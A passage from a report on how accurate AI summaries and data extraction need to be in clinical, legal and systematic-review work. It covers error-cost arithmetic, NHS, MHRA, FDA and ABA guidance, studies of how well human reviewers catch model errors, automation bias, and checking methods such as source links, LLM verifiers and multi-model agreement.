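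Errors can also cluster by type of question. Suppose every document has 16 simple facts, which the model gets right 97 percent of the time, and four dates and times, which it gets right 62 percent of the time. (The models in Matheson and colleagues' heart registry study scored 62 percent on timing questions.) Overall accuracy is again 90 percent, but only 9 percent of documents are error-free, because every document contains the hard questions. However, a checker knows where to look, and correcting only the four dates and times in each document would raise the share of error-free documents to 61 percent.

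### What an error costs

Most work doesn't need error-free documents. In the GPT-4 notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, about one error in five was major, counting both hallucinations and omissions. If the same share applied to documents with 20 facts each at 90 percent accuracy, each fact would have a 2 percent chance of a major error, and 67 percent of documents would have no major errors. At 70 percent accuracy, only 29 percent would have none.

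Whether a given accuracy is enough depends on what the errors cost and what it costs to prevent them. A professional can use the model's output unchecked, check it first, or do the work by hand. The expected cost per document is:

- unchecked use: e × L
- checked use: c + (1 − s) × e × L
- manual work: m + h × L

Here e is the expected number of errors in the model's output, and L is the average cost of an error that nobody corrects. Checking costs c and catches a share s of the errors. Manual work costs m and leaves h errors. The cost of running the model is usually small enough to ignore. The best option is the one with the lowest total cost.

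The next table applies this rule to two invented tasks, each with 20 facts per document and a model that is 90 percent accurate. In the low-stakes task, a consultant uses summaries of trade articles to decide which ones to read, and an error wastes about a dollar's worth of time. In the high-stakes task, a lawyer extracts the main terms of a contract for a client. One error in 50 costs the client $50,000 and the others cost nothing, so the average error costs $1,000.

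| | Choosing articles | Extracting contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the model's output (e) | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost of an uncorrected error (L) | $1 | $1,000 |
| Cost of checking (c) | $10 | $200 |
| Share of errors caught (s) | 70% | 70% |
| Cost of manual work (m) | $30 | $600 |
| Errors in manual work (h) | 1 | 1 |
| **Total, unchecked use** | **$2** | **$2,000** |
| **Total, checked use** | **$10.60** | **$800** |
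| **Total, manual work** | **$31** | **$1,600** |

For the articles, unchecked summaries are by far the cheapest option. They would still be the cheapest at 70 percent accuracy, because the errors would cost $6 per article and checking would cost $10.

For the contract, manual work costs least if the model is less than about 77 percent accurate, and checking the model's output costs least between 77 and 98.6 percent. Above that, checking costs more than the errors it prevents. So a lawyer should not use a tool that is 70 percent accurate, but could use one that is 90 percent accurate and check its output.

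These boundaries depend on the other numbers. If the lawyer caught fewer than 30 percent of the model's errors, manual work would be better even with a model that was 90 percent accurate. If the lawyer made only 0.2 errors per contract when working by hand, manual work would cost $800, the same as having the lawyer check the model's output.

One limit of the rule is that it uses averages, which can hide rare disasters. Under the rule, it is better to use the output unchecked at 99 percent accuracy, even though one contract in 250 would contain an error that costs a client $50,000. A large firm might be able to absorb that loss, but the client might not. The rule also assumes that the cost of checking is fixed, but correcting a very bad draft can take longer than starting again, as happened at the office with the scanner.

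Covidence avoids the problem with averages by judging each task on its worst outcome and on how much control the reviewer has. One feature suggests who sponsored a study, shows a supporting quotation and makes the reviewer accept or reject the suggestion. A wrong sponsor would have little effect on a review's conclusions, so Covidence required precision and recall of only 80 to 85 percent. It released the feature after it reached 92.2 percent precision and 100 percent recall on 107 studies. Covidence required 98 percent recall for automatic exclusion, because it could distort a whole review without anyone deciding on each study.

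### Why every item needs checking

Checking takes so much work because a wrong fact usually looks just like a right one. If a summary has 18 correct facts and two wrong ones, a reader has to check all 20 to be sure of finding both errors. Checking ten at random leaves a 76 percent chance of missing at least one.

Higher accuracy doesn't reduce the work of checking much. At 99 percent, about four in five summaries have no errors, but the reader can't tell which ones without checking. The reader also has to check about 100 facts to find one error, compared with ten at 90 percent.

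Errors in scanned text are easier to correct than a language model's errors. Anyone can see that "tbe" is wrong without looking at the original page, so the staff who corrected the scanned manuals knew where most of the errors were. If a model gives a dose as 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg, the wrong figure looks just as plausible, and a reader has to check the source to find the mistake.

A tool that marked doubtful facts could save a lot of time. If it marked four of the 20 facts, including both errors, the reader would have only four to check. But the marks would have to be reliable, and Matheson's models seldom declined to answer the timing questions, even though they often got them wrong.

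Omissions are more expensive to find than wrong facts. The lawyer in the example can check 20 listed terms for $200, but looking for missing terms costs nearly as much as doing the work by hand.

### People make errors too

People make errors in this work too, so a model's 90 percent accuracy should be compared with theirs. In one experiment on data extraction, people got about a quarter of the items wrong, and the lawyers' summaries in the Vals AI report contained only half of the required points. Reviewers also make errors when they screen abstracts to decide which studies might belong in a research review. Flemyng et al. (2025), a joint statement by four organisations that publish such reviews, cites an estimate that a person screening alone has a 13 percent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. The statement suggests that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second reviewer.

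This reply is good for tasks where researchers have scored people and models in the same way and found that people do no better. These probably include extracting data from research papers and some of the summarising that busy doctors and lawyers do. The reply is poor for heart registries, where trained abstractors were much more accurate than the models.

The same number of errors can have different consequences when a model makes them instead of people. A tired lawyer will probably misread a clause only once, but a model that misreads a standard clause may do so in all 200 contracts that contain it, which could expose a client to the same hidden risk in each one. A repeated error is easier to correct once somebody notices it, but until then it can do much more damage than scattered errors.

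### When nobody would read the document

For many documents, such as the Italian tax judgments, if a model doesn't read them, realistically nobody will. The comparison then has a fourth option, which is to leave them unread and accept the consequences of not knowing what they contain.

Suppose an investigator has 10,000 old complaint letters and time to read 500. A hundred of the letters report a serious fault. If the investigator picks 500 letters at random, about five will report a serious fault. A model with 70 percent recall and 50 percent precision would produce a list of 140 letters, 70 of which report one. The investigator could read the whole list with time to spare, so even a mediocre model would help them find 14 times as many serious complaints.

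The reply applies to archives, backlogs and other collections too large for anyone to read, but not to documents that a professional has to read anyway, such as a client's contract or the recent notes on a hospital patient.

Using a model can also give false reassurance. An investigator who has read 500 of 10,000 letters knows that 9,500 remain unread and can say so in the report. After a model has gone through all 10,000, the investigator might report only 70 serious complaints, even if the model missed others.

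### Drafts and search aids

More errors are acceptable in a draft than in a final record if someone who can recognise them corrects them before anyone relies on the draft. A doctor who has just seen a patient can quickly check a draft note against their memory of the conversation. Checking a summary of a 500-page record from another hospital takes longer because the doctor has no such memory of its contents.

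A search aid can often have low precision, but it still needs high recall, as in the search for change-of-control clauses.

Li and colleagues used similar reasoning to set targets for data extraction in meta-analyses. They allowed more errors in descriptive details than in the results that determine a review's conclusions.

| Type of data | Target recall | Target precision | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
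| Study details | 80% | 90% | Reviews if the model's confidence is low |
| Risk of bias | 85% | 95% | Interprets unclear cases |
| Statistical results | 90% | 95% | Verifies the results |

A person has to verify the statistical results even at 90 percent recall and 95 percent precision. Li and colleagues describe extracting study details as achievable now, but none of their models met both of those targets for any type of data when averaged over all the papers. Grok-3 came closest on study details, with 84.1 percent recall and 88.7 percent precision. The models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may do better.

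A lower standard for drafts is safe only if someone corrects them. A common example is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to review. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*).

### What medical rules require

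Health authorities in England don't specify how accurate an ambient scribe's output must be. Healthcare professionals must check and correct the output before adding it to a record, and they keep full responsibility for the record's accuracy, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

In July 2026, NHS England wrote to health service leaders (*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, 2026), repeating that users must review and approve the products' output before relying on it. It also asked organisations to consider automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

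NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives buyers more detailed advice. It tells each organisation to define its own measures of accuracy and to audit the notes. It suggests 99.9 percent as an example target for uptime, the share of time a system is working, but leaves the accuracy target to the organisation.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, considers a product's purpose when deciding whether it is a medical device. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a tool that only summarises a consultation or drafts a discharge letter for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The same tool is a device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment. A tool that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself is also a device.

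The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) worries that this approach puts responsibility on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates also complain that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products without any training to do so. The rules may change, as the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a commission on regulating AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

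The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach. Software that summarises patient data may fall outside its medical device rules, as JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* explains. One condition, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. Software for time-critical decisions stays under the device rules, and the FDA warns that clinicians are especially likely to rely too much on software when time is short.

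### What legal guidance requires

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises lawyers that how much checking they need to do depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found them accurate. The opinion is advisory, and it doesn't specify how large the set should be or what score counts as accurate.

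A random test set can miss important clauses when they are rare. If 10 contracts out of 200 have a change-of-control clause, a test set of 20 would contain only one of them on average, with about a one in three chance of containing none. A tool could then pass the test without having to find the clause the client cares about most.

### Numerical limits in evidence synthesis

Organisations that publish systematic reviews have come closest to setting a minimum accuracy for AI, but the joint statement by Flemyng et al. doesn't give a number. It supports the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review, and they should consider who will use the review and how much risk of error is tolerable.

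In *Right tool, right job*, a Cochrane article on choosing AI tools, Flemyng says there is no agreement on what is good enough. The current RAISE recommendation for every tool based on a large language model is to "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers have to verify the output themselves or test the tool within their own review.

*Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports a survey of 92 people with an interest in the field, who expected 95 percent for data extraction with AI. For the precision of literature searches, they expected 70 to 72.5 percent from people alone and 75 to 80 percent with AI, a somewhat higher standard. Some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant, which makes the exact numbers less reliable. Respondents generally supported using AI as long as no errors affected a review's findings.

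Cochrane is now testing AI tools against fixed limits in a project called CESAR. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*. The project will compare the tools with the usual human process during updates of about 15 Cochrane reviews, and it can drop or add tools along the way.

For data extraction, CESAR will stop using a tool if its measured recall is below 92 percent, or if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall is below 97 percent. A tool that found 95 of 100 values could stay in the study because its true recall could plausibly be 97 percent, but one that found 950 of 1,000 would be dropped because the larger sample makes that implausible. The corresponding limits for major errors are 3 and 2 percent.

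These limits are demanding. In the earlier comparison of Claude's drafts with human data extraction, recall was 89.4 percent for drafts that a person had checked and 86.5 percent for people working without AI. On those figures, a tool could have higher recall than people and still fall below CESAR's limit, although the two projects may not measure recall in exactly the same way.

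## Does human review catch the errors?

Medical and legal guidance both rely on a professional to check a model's output. The contract example in the last section did too, and it assumed that the lawyer caught 70 percent of the errors. That figure was invented. If the real share is much lower, checked output is less reliable than its users think.

### What a check leaves behind

A simple formula gives the number of errors that remain after a review:

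errors remaining = errors made × (1 − share caught)

If a model fills in 50 fields from a long document and gets 10 percent wrong, it makes five errors. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of those errors finds four and misses one.

If filling in a field by hand takes three minutes, filling in all 50 takes 150 minutes. If checking a field takes one minute and redoing each of the four wrong ones takes three, the reviewer needs 50 + 12 = 62 minutes and saves 88.

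This assumes that the reviewer can check each field against a single passage. But if the model leaves a field blank, the reviewer has to look through the whole document to be sure the fact isn't there. If that takes an hour, the job takes 122 minutes and about two thirds of the time saved is lost.

| Type of check | Errors found | Errors left | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | 4 | 1 | 62 minutes |
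| Catches 80%, with an hour's rereading | 4 | 1 | 122 minutes |
| Catches 30% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 54.5 minutes |

Reviewers who catch fewer errors finish sooner because they have fewer corrections to make. An organisation that measures only the time saved could therefore mistake poor checking for efficiency.

People's own estimates of the time saved can be wrong too. The doctors in Stanford's pilot thought they were saving more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but the record system's logs showed at most three. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a model's draft reply to a patient's message may take longer than writing the reply oneself.

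### How many errors reviewers catch

Few experiments measure the share of errors caught, because researchers have to know about every error before the review starts. Biro and colleagues (2025) measured it for replies to patients, not summaries. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors (PCMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the errors properly, so only 25 to 35 percent caught them.

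This was a simulation, and the doctors might have been more careful with their own patients. But a reply to a message is usually much shorter than a summary of a hospital stay, so errors in it should be easier to find.

Human review worked much better in a test at a Seoul hospital, but the result is based on only one error. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency doctors edited a model's drafts of discharge notes for 50 patients. The team found one fabrication in the drafts, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

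These doctors had the unusual advantage of already knowing the cases. They had written notes by hand for the same 50 patients in an earlier session, with only an hour's break before they saw the drafts. This probably helped them spot the splint, and may also explain part of the time saving, from a median of 69.5 seconds per note to 32.

### The NYU Langone pilot

The best-known test of reviewed summaries comes from NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 admissions from December 2023. Each admission had two summaries of the hospital stay, one by the patient's doctors and one by an Epic tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

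Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the accounts. They read a patient's record for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each account, without knowing who or what had written it. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons.

The residents changed just under a third of the model's text and nearly half of the doctors'. The senior doctors found the edited version of the model's text more complete, but they also found more false statements in it. Of 200 comparisons, they judged that the doctors' version had fewer false statements in 52 and the model's had fewer in 19, and they saw no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, they rated the doctors' version only slightly better. Ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly.

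The residents' light editing could mean that they trusted the model's fluent text and missed its errors, or that the drafts needed little work. Small told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The model's drafts were also longer, which lowers the percentage changed, and the difference in the number of characters changed was not statistically significant.

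Nobody counted the errors in the drafts before the residents edited them, so the pilot can't show what share the residents caught. The paper lists automation bias as one possible cause of the extra errors. Another is that the models could not take in a whole record at once, so the tool summarised the notes and then summarised the summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. The team also acknowledges that three minutes may have been too short. The result is still a warning, because the edited summaries went to the senior doctors with more errors than the edited human-written ones.

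### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites older research, in settings such as aviation, on two forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Someone who reads a faulty summary can make both mistakes, overlooking omissions and believing false statements.

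The clearest measurement comes from X-ray images rather than documents. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

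When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The radiologists had the image in front of them the whole time, so access to the source did not prevent these errors. The figures may not apply to documents, since rating a mammogram takes more judgement than comparing a dose in a summary with the dose in a chart.

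In ordinary work, many people don't check everything. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used chatbots for clinical documents at least once a week. These regular users said they checked about 70 percent of the outputs line by line. If they caught 80 percent of the errors in those outputs and none in the rest, they would catch 56 percent overall. In the example with 50 fields, an average of 2.2 errors would remain instead of one.

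The 70 percent figure is the users' own estimate and could be generous. Of the 56, 64 percent had come across an error that could have affected a patient if it had gone into the record. The other 36 percent may also have received such errors without noticing them.

Users who trusted the output more tended to check less of it. The correlation was modest, and a survey can't show which caused which, but a better model may not reduce the errors left after review if it also leads people to check less. If a new model made half as many errors in the 50 fields, but the reviewer checked less and caught 60 percent of them instead of 80, one error would still remain.

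Scepticism may not prevent this. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had both user reviews and AI summaries. Most said they preferred the reviews, and sided with them when the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people said it was. People reading user reviews have less at stake than doctors or lawyers, but the finding suggests that a general warning to distrust AI may have little effect on people who believe they already distrust it.

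### When the summary changes the reviewer's memory

Checking a draft note from memory works only if reading the draft doesn't alter the memory.

In hundreds of psychology studies, researchers have shown people an event, given them misleading information about it, and then asked what they remembered. People have recalled a yield sign when they had seen a stop sign, or a brown jacket when it was green. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

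The people in those studies had seen an event, so the effect may be weaker for documents. A lawyer who doubts a summary of a contract can read the clause in the original. The effect seems most relevant to a consultation or a court hearing, where the reviewer may have only memory to rely on. It may also apply to a long file that the reviewer read last week and doesn't intend to reopen.

*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with written sources. In the experiment, 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report on it that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors made people's memory of the incident significantly worse.

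The team also tested two safeguards: telling people to look for errors and showing them the police officer's body camera footage. They reduced the harm but did not remove it. The journal abstract calls them "largely effective", while the same researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), says they gave partial protection.

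Not every experiment has found that misleading summaries create false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes one in which people read an article and then a misleading summary of it. They had slightly more false memories than people who read an honest summary, but the difference could have been chance. Talking to a misleading chatbot had a much larger effect. So a bad summary can distort what people remember of a text, but it's unclear how often. A doctor who jots down the main points before opening the draft can check it against those notes instead of relying on memory.

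### Which errors get past a reviewer

The splint error in Seoul was easy to catch because it described something that had not happened to a patient the doctors knew. Reviewers also correct many errors of detail. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often changed names, doses and the details of tests and procedures. But a study of edits only captures what reviewers noticed.

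Plausible distortions are harder for reviewers to catch. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model summarised a simulated patient record and wrote that the patient's diabetes medication had gone up because of "worsening control". The dose had gone up, and worsening control is a common reason for raising it, but the record shows it was raised because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. The repeat blood test that would have shown how well the diabetes was controlled had not been done.

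Nothing in that sentence looks wrong to a doctor. The person rating the summary found the mistake by checking the full record. A doctor who read only the summary might think the disease was getting worse and add a second drug.

Omissions are even harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there, as *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out. Gartlehner and colleagues similarly found that missing values were still the most common error after a person had checked Claude's drafts. They were also the most common error when people worked without the model, so the difficulty isn't specific to checking a model's work.

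The Seoul study suggests that reviewers miss some omissions because they wouldn't have thought to include those facts themselves. Song's team found six omissions in the model's drafts and looked for the same six items in notes that doctors had written by hand. The doctors had left them out in 21 of 36 cases. The team takes this as a sign that the items were not very important, which may also be right.

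Knowing what a tool tends to leave out can help reviewers catch omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often omitted patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms that patients had reported. It suggests that clinicians with little time should concentrate on these. Checking whether a note says how a patient is coping at home is easier than checking whether anything is missing.

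### Where review has worked

The strongest evidence in favour of review is a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked 17 doctors in the eye department to write discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight doctors edited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model, and nine wrote the documents themselves. Specialists then rated the documents from 0 to 10 without knowing how the doctors had produced them.

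| Document | Discharge summaries | Referral letters |
|---|---|---|
| Model's draft, edited by a doctor | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Doctor working alone | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Model's draft, unedited | 6.0 | 5.3 |

The drafts were rated the worst of the documents before doctors edited them and the best afterwards. In the main analysis, the advantage over doctors working alone was statistically significant only for the referral letters, and only one specialist rated each document. The drafts didn't save a significant amount of time either. On average, doctors who had them finished summaries about a minute sooner but took almost a minute longer over the letters.

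In Seoul, editing improved the drafts much less. It made them more concise, but their average scores fell from 4.45 to 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and from 4.34 to 4.23 for completeness. The doctors may have cut useful details along with the padding. These differences were tiny, and they were no longer significant when the team counted only the scores each rater gave on first seeing a draft. The Seoul model had been trained on the hospital's own records and its drafts were already better than the doctors' notes, so reviewers had less to fix than in Kyoto.

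Review has also worked well on dictated notes. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Reviewers probably catch fewer of a language model's errors, because speech recognition errors, like the scanning errors in the military manuals, are often words that make no sense in their sentence, which makes them easier to notice.

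Time seems to matter, although none of these experiments compared reviewers given more time with reviewers given less. The NYU residents had three minutes per summary, and the Seoul doctors typically took about half a minute on much shorter notes. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one draft note. A hospital that gives a doctor one minute to approve a summary of a week's stay should not expect the doctor to find many of the errors.

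Links from each statement to its source make checking faster. NYU Langone added them after its pilot and, according to Becker's Hospital Review, plans a randomised trial of the tool. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked models' answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and took nearly 25 percent less time when the supporting facts were highlighted. The paper also cites earlier evidence that poor highlights make people less accurate. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) reports that people checked summaries better with a tool that linked claims to evidence and laid the sources out visually than with a simpler tool.

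However, a link can only lead to the source of something in the summary. If a tool finds two of a contract's three warranty disclaimers, both links will lead to genuine clauses, and the lawyer will feel more confident in an incomplete list.

Whether reviewers catch errors may depend most on how well they already know the case. The Seoul doctors, who did well, had just written up the same patients, while the NYU residents had only ten minutes with each patient's record. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove the point, but it makes sense, because a reviewer who knows the case can notice a missing diagnosis without searching for it. Unfortunately, the doctors who most need a summary are those meeting the patient for the first time, and they can check it only by reading the record.

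## What lowers the error rate, and how can a tool be tested before use?

Reviewers often miss errors, especially when they don't know the case. Some remedies make errors easier to find, and others are meant to reduce the number the model makes. Most help somewhat, but an organisation still needs to test any tool on its own documents.

### Links from each claim to its source

Duke University's health system built Scout, a tool that searches a patient's record to answer a question and links each claim to its source passage. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 clinical staff complete ten tasks each, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. They did five with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in random order. None of the staff knew the patients. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which method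 had produced them.

A typical task took 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, a saving of 37.6 percent. On a scale from 0 to 10, completeness averaged 8.2 with Scout and 7.4 without. Accuracy averaged 8.3 with Scout and 8.1 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is good evidence for the tool as a whole, but measuring how much the links contributed would require a comparison with a version of Scout that had no links. The participants also knew they were in a trial and were told to verify their work, conditions that may not hold in a busy clinic.

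A link to a source can also mislead readers when the source is out of date. Gao and colleagues checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand, and some of the few faulty ones came from old notes that newer notes contradicted. A reader who follows the link from such a claim will find a real passage that supports it, and may not look for the newer notes.

### Automatic checking against the record

VeriFact, the Stanford system for checking hospital summaries, automatically compares each claim in a summary with up to 50 facts retrieved from the patient's notes. An LLM judge then gives a verdict on the claim and a reason.

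Chung and colleagues report that, on single claims, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict up to 88.8 percent of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with one another 88.5 percent of the time. VeriFact's agreement reached 92.7 percent on whole sentences, but that figure isn't comparable with the clinicians' 88.5 percent. A majority verdict is also easier to match than one colleague's opinion, because it smooths out individual mistakes, so VeriFact seems about as good as a typical clinician but not clearly better. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2 percent rather than 92.7, from the version published in a journal.

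Results depend heavily on retrieval, because a true claim looks unsupported if the system doesn't retrieve the right passage. In one setup that only had to separate supported sentences from the rest, agreement rose from 74 to 93 percent when VeriFact retrieved 50 facts per sentence instead of five.

VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, which often include things that aren't in the notes. Agreement on the same two-way choice was about 79 percent. A hospital should therefore expect more false alarms if it runs the check after a doctor has edited the draft rather than before.

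Gao and colleagues used a modified version of VeriFact to check 187 claims in Scout's output. It flagged 17, but 11 of those had support in the record. All 170 claims that it passed were correct. The false flags make it a poor way to measure an error rate, but it might save reviewers time by letting them check 17 claims instead of 187. The 187 claims came from only five patients, so this is weak evidence that the claims it passes can be left unchecked.

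### Lists of facts that should be there

VeriFact can't find omissions because it checks only what the summary contains. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a check in which a panel of LLM judges starts from a list of key facts and looks for each one in the summary.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) applies a similar idea to sworn testimony, where one transcript can run to hundreds of pages. A model lists the facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers, and a second model marks each one as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer sees the missing facts and decides which to add. The tool can also show two summaries side by side and highlight the facts that appear in only one.

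It also checks citations. In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited lines gave the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the tool marked the citation as insufficient. A lawyer who glanced at the lines and saw "$10 million" could easily have missed the omission.

Farzi and colleagues built a prototype using nine transcripts and did not test it with users, so nobody knows whether it reduces errors. Its main weakness is that a model writes the list of missing facts. If the model overlooks a fact in the transcript, the list will omit it, and the lawyer may assume the list is complete.

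### Asking more than once

The same model can give different answers to the same request. Romanov, Bax and Niederer had seven models each extract measurements five times from 18 papers on a heart muscle protein (*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, 2026). On average, the models got 76.4 percent of the values right in all five runs and 4.4 percent wrong in all five. The other 19.2 percent were right in some runs and wrong in others.

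Running a model five times and taking the answer it gives at least three times helps a little, but it can't correct an error that the model makes every time. By the paper's figures, this method raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points over a single run. Kimi K2.6, one of the least consistent models, gained 6.5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing.

A second model might correct the first model's errors, as in the double extraction that people do for research reviews. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 48 fields from each of eight studies of repeat knee ligament surgery in young people. Each model got about 85 percent of the 384 fields fully right.

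The models gave the same answer in 342 fields, but 27 of those shared answers were incomplete. In another 15 fields, both models were wrong, and the paper doesn't report whether their wrong answers matched. If a person had looked only at the disagreements and resolved them all correctly, between 89 and 93 percent of the fields would have been right. The person would have checked at most 42 of the 384 fields.

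That is a useful gain for little work, but smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, at least one model was fully right in 95.1 percent of fields, whereas the counts in the results add up to 339 of the 384 fields, or 88 percent. Neither model was fully right in the other 45, so a person choosing between their two answers could not have got a fully correct one.

### Why agreement can prove little

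Models learn from much of the same text and make mistakes on the same passages, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated and they rarely got the same field wrong. A correlation measures how far their errors coincide. It is 0 if an error by one model doesn't help predict an error by the other, and 1 if they always fail together.

Suppose two models are each 90 percent accurate on 1,000 yes-or-no fields, and a person checks only the fields on which they disagree.

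| | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Models disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |

When the models' errors are correlated, the person has half as many fields to check than if the errors were independent, but more than five times as many errors get through because the models give the same wrong answers.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some tasks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. The team uses this formula to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

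effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. The team also made ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two different prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from one company and from several. Pairing a leading model with a smaller, weaker one made errors much more independent, with a correlation of 0.07. But a weaker model will often disagree when the stronger one is right, which gives the person more to check.

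Voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. The vote may have scored lower partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so errors should match less often when models have to write out a dose or a clause.

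The evidence on extraction is thin. *OpenExtract* (2026) compared three models with two researchers on ten papers, and the models agreed more with one another than with the researchers. Panels of models can still be useful. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* tested a panel of five models on summaries of cancer research. The panel matched the experts best when it accepted a claim only if four of the five models supported it.

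### Letting the model decline to answer

Another remedy is to tell the model to leave a field blank or mark it uncertain when it can't find a reliable answer. This has worked well when the answer really was missing, as with the incomplete tables in the bladder cancer test.

It helped little in the heart registry study, where a patient's record could contain several different times for the same event. A model can probably detect a missing number more easily than a wrong choice among four arrival times.

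Comparing repeated runs may be a better way to spot errors than relying on the model's own confidence. In Romanov's five runs, roughly one value in five was right in some runs and wrong in others. If a person had checked and corrected those values, about 96 percent of all values would have been right.

A tool that can decline to answer needs two scores, one for the accuracy of its answers and one for the share of questions it answers. If it answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 76 right, its answers are 95 percent accurate, but someone still has to answer the other 20 questions by hand. A vendor who quotes only the accuracy figure leaves out that work.

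### Agents that search the file

A model given a whole file at once has a single pass to pick out each fact. An agent can open documents one at a time, search them for a name or date, and reopen them when it finds an inconsistency. *Parthenon Law* compared the two approaches on Harvey's benchmark of 1,251 legal tasks, using the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, throughout.

| How the model worked | Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
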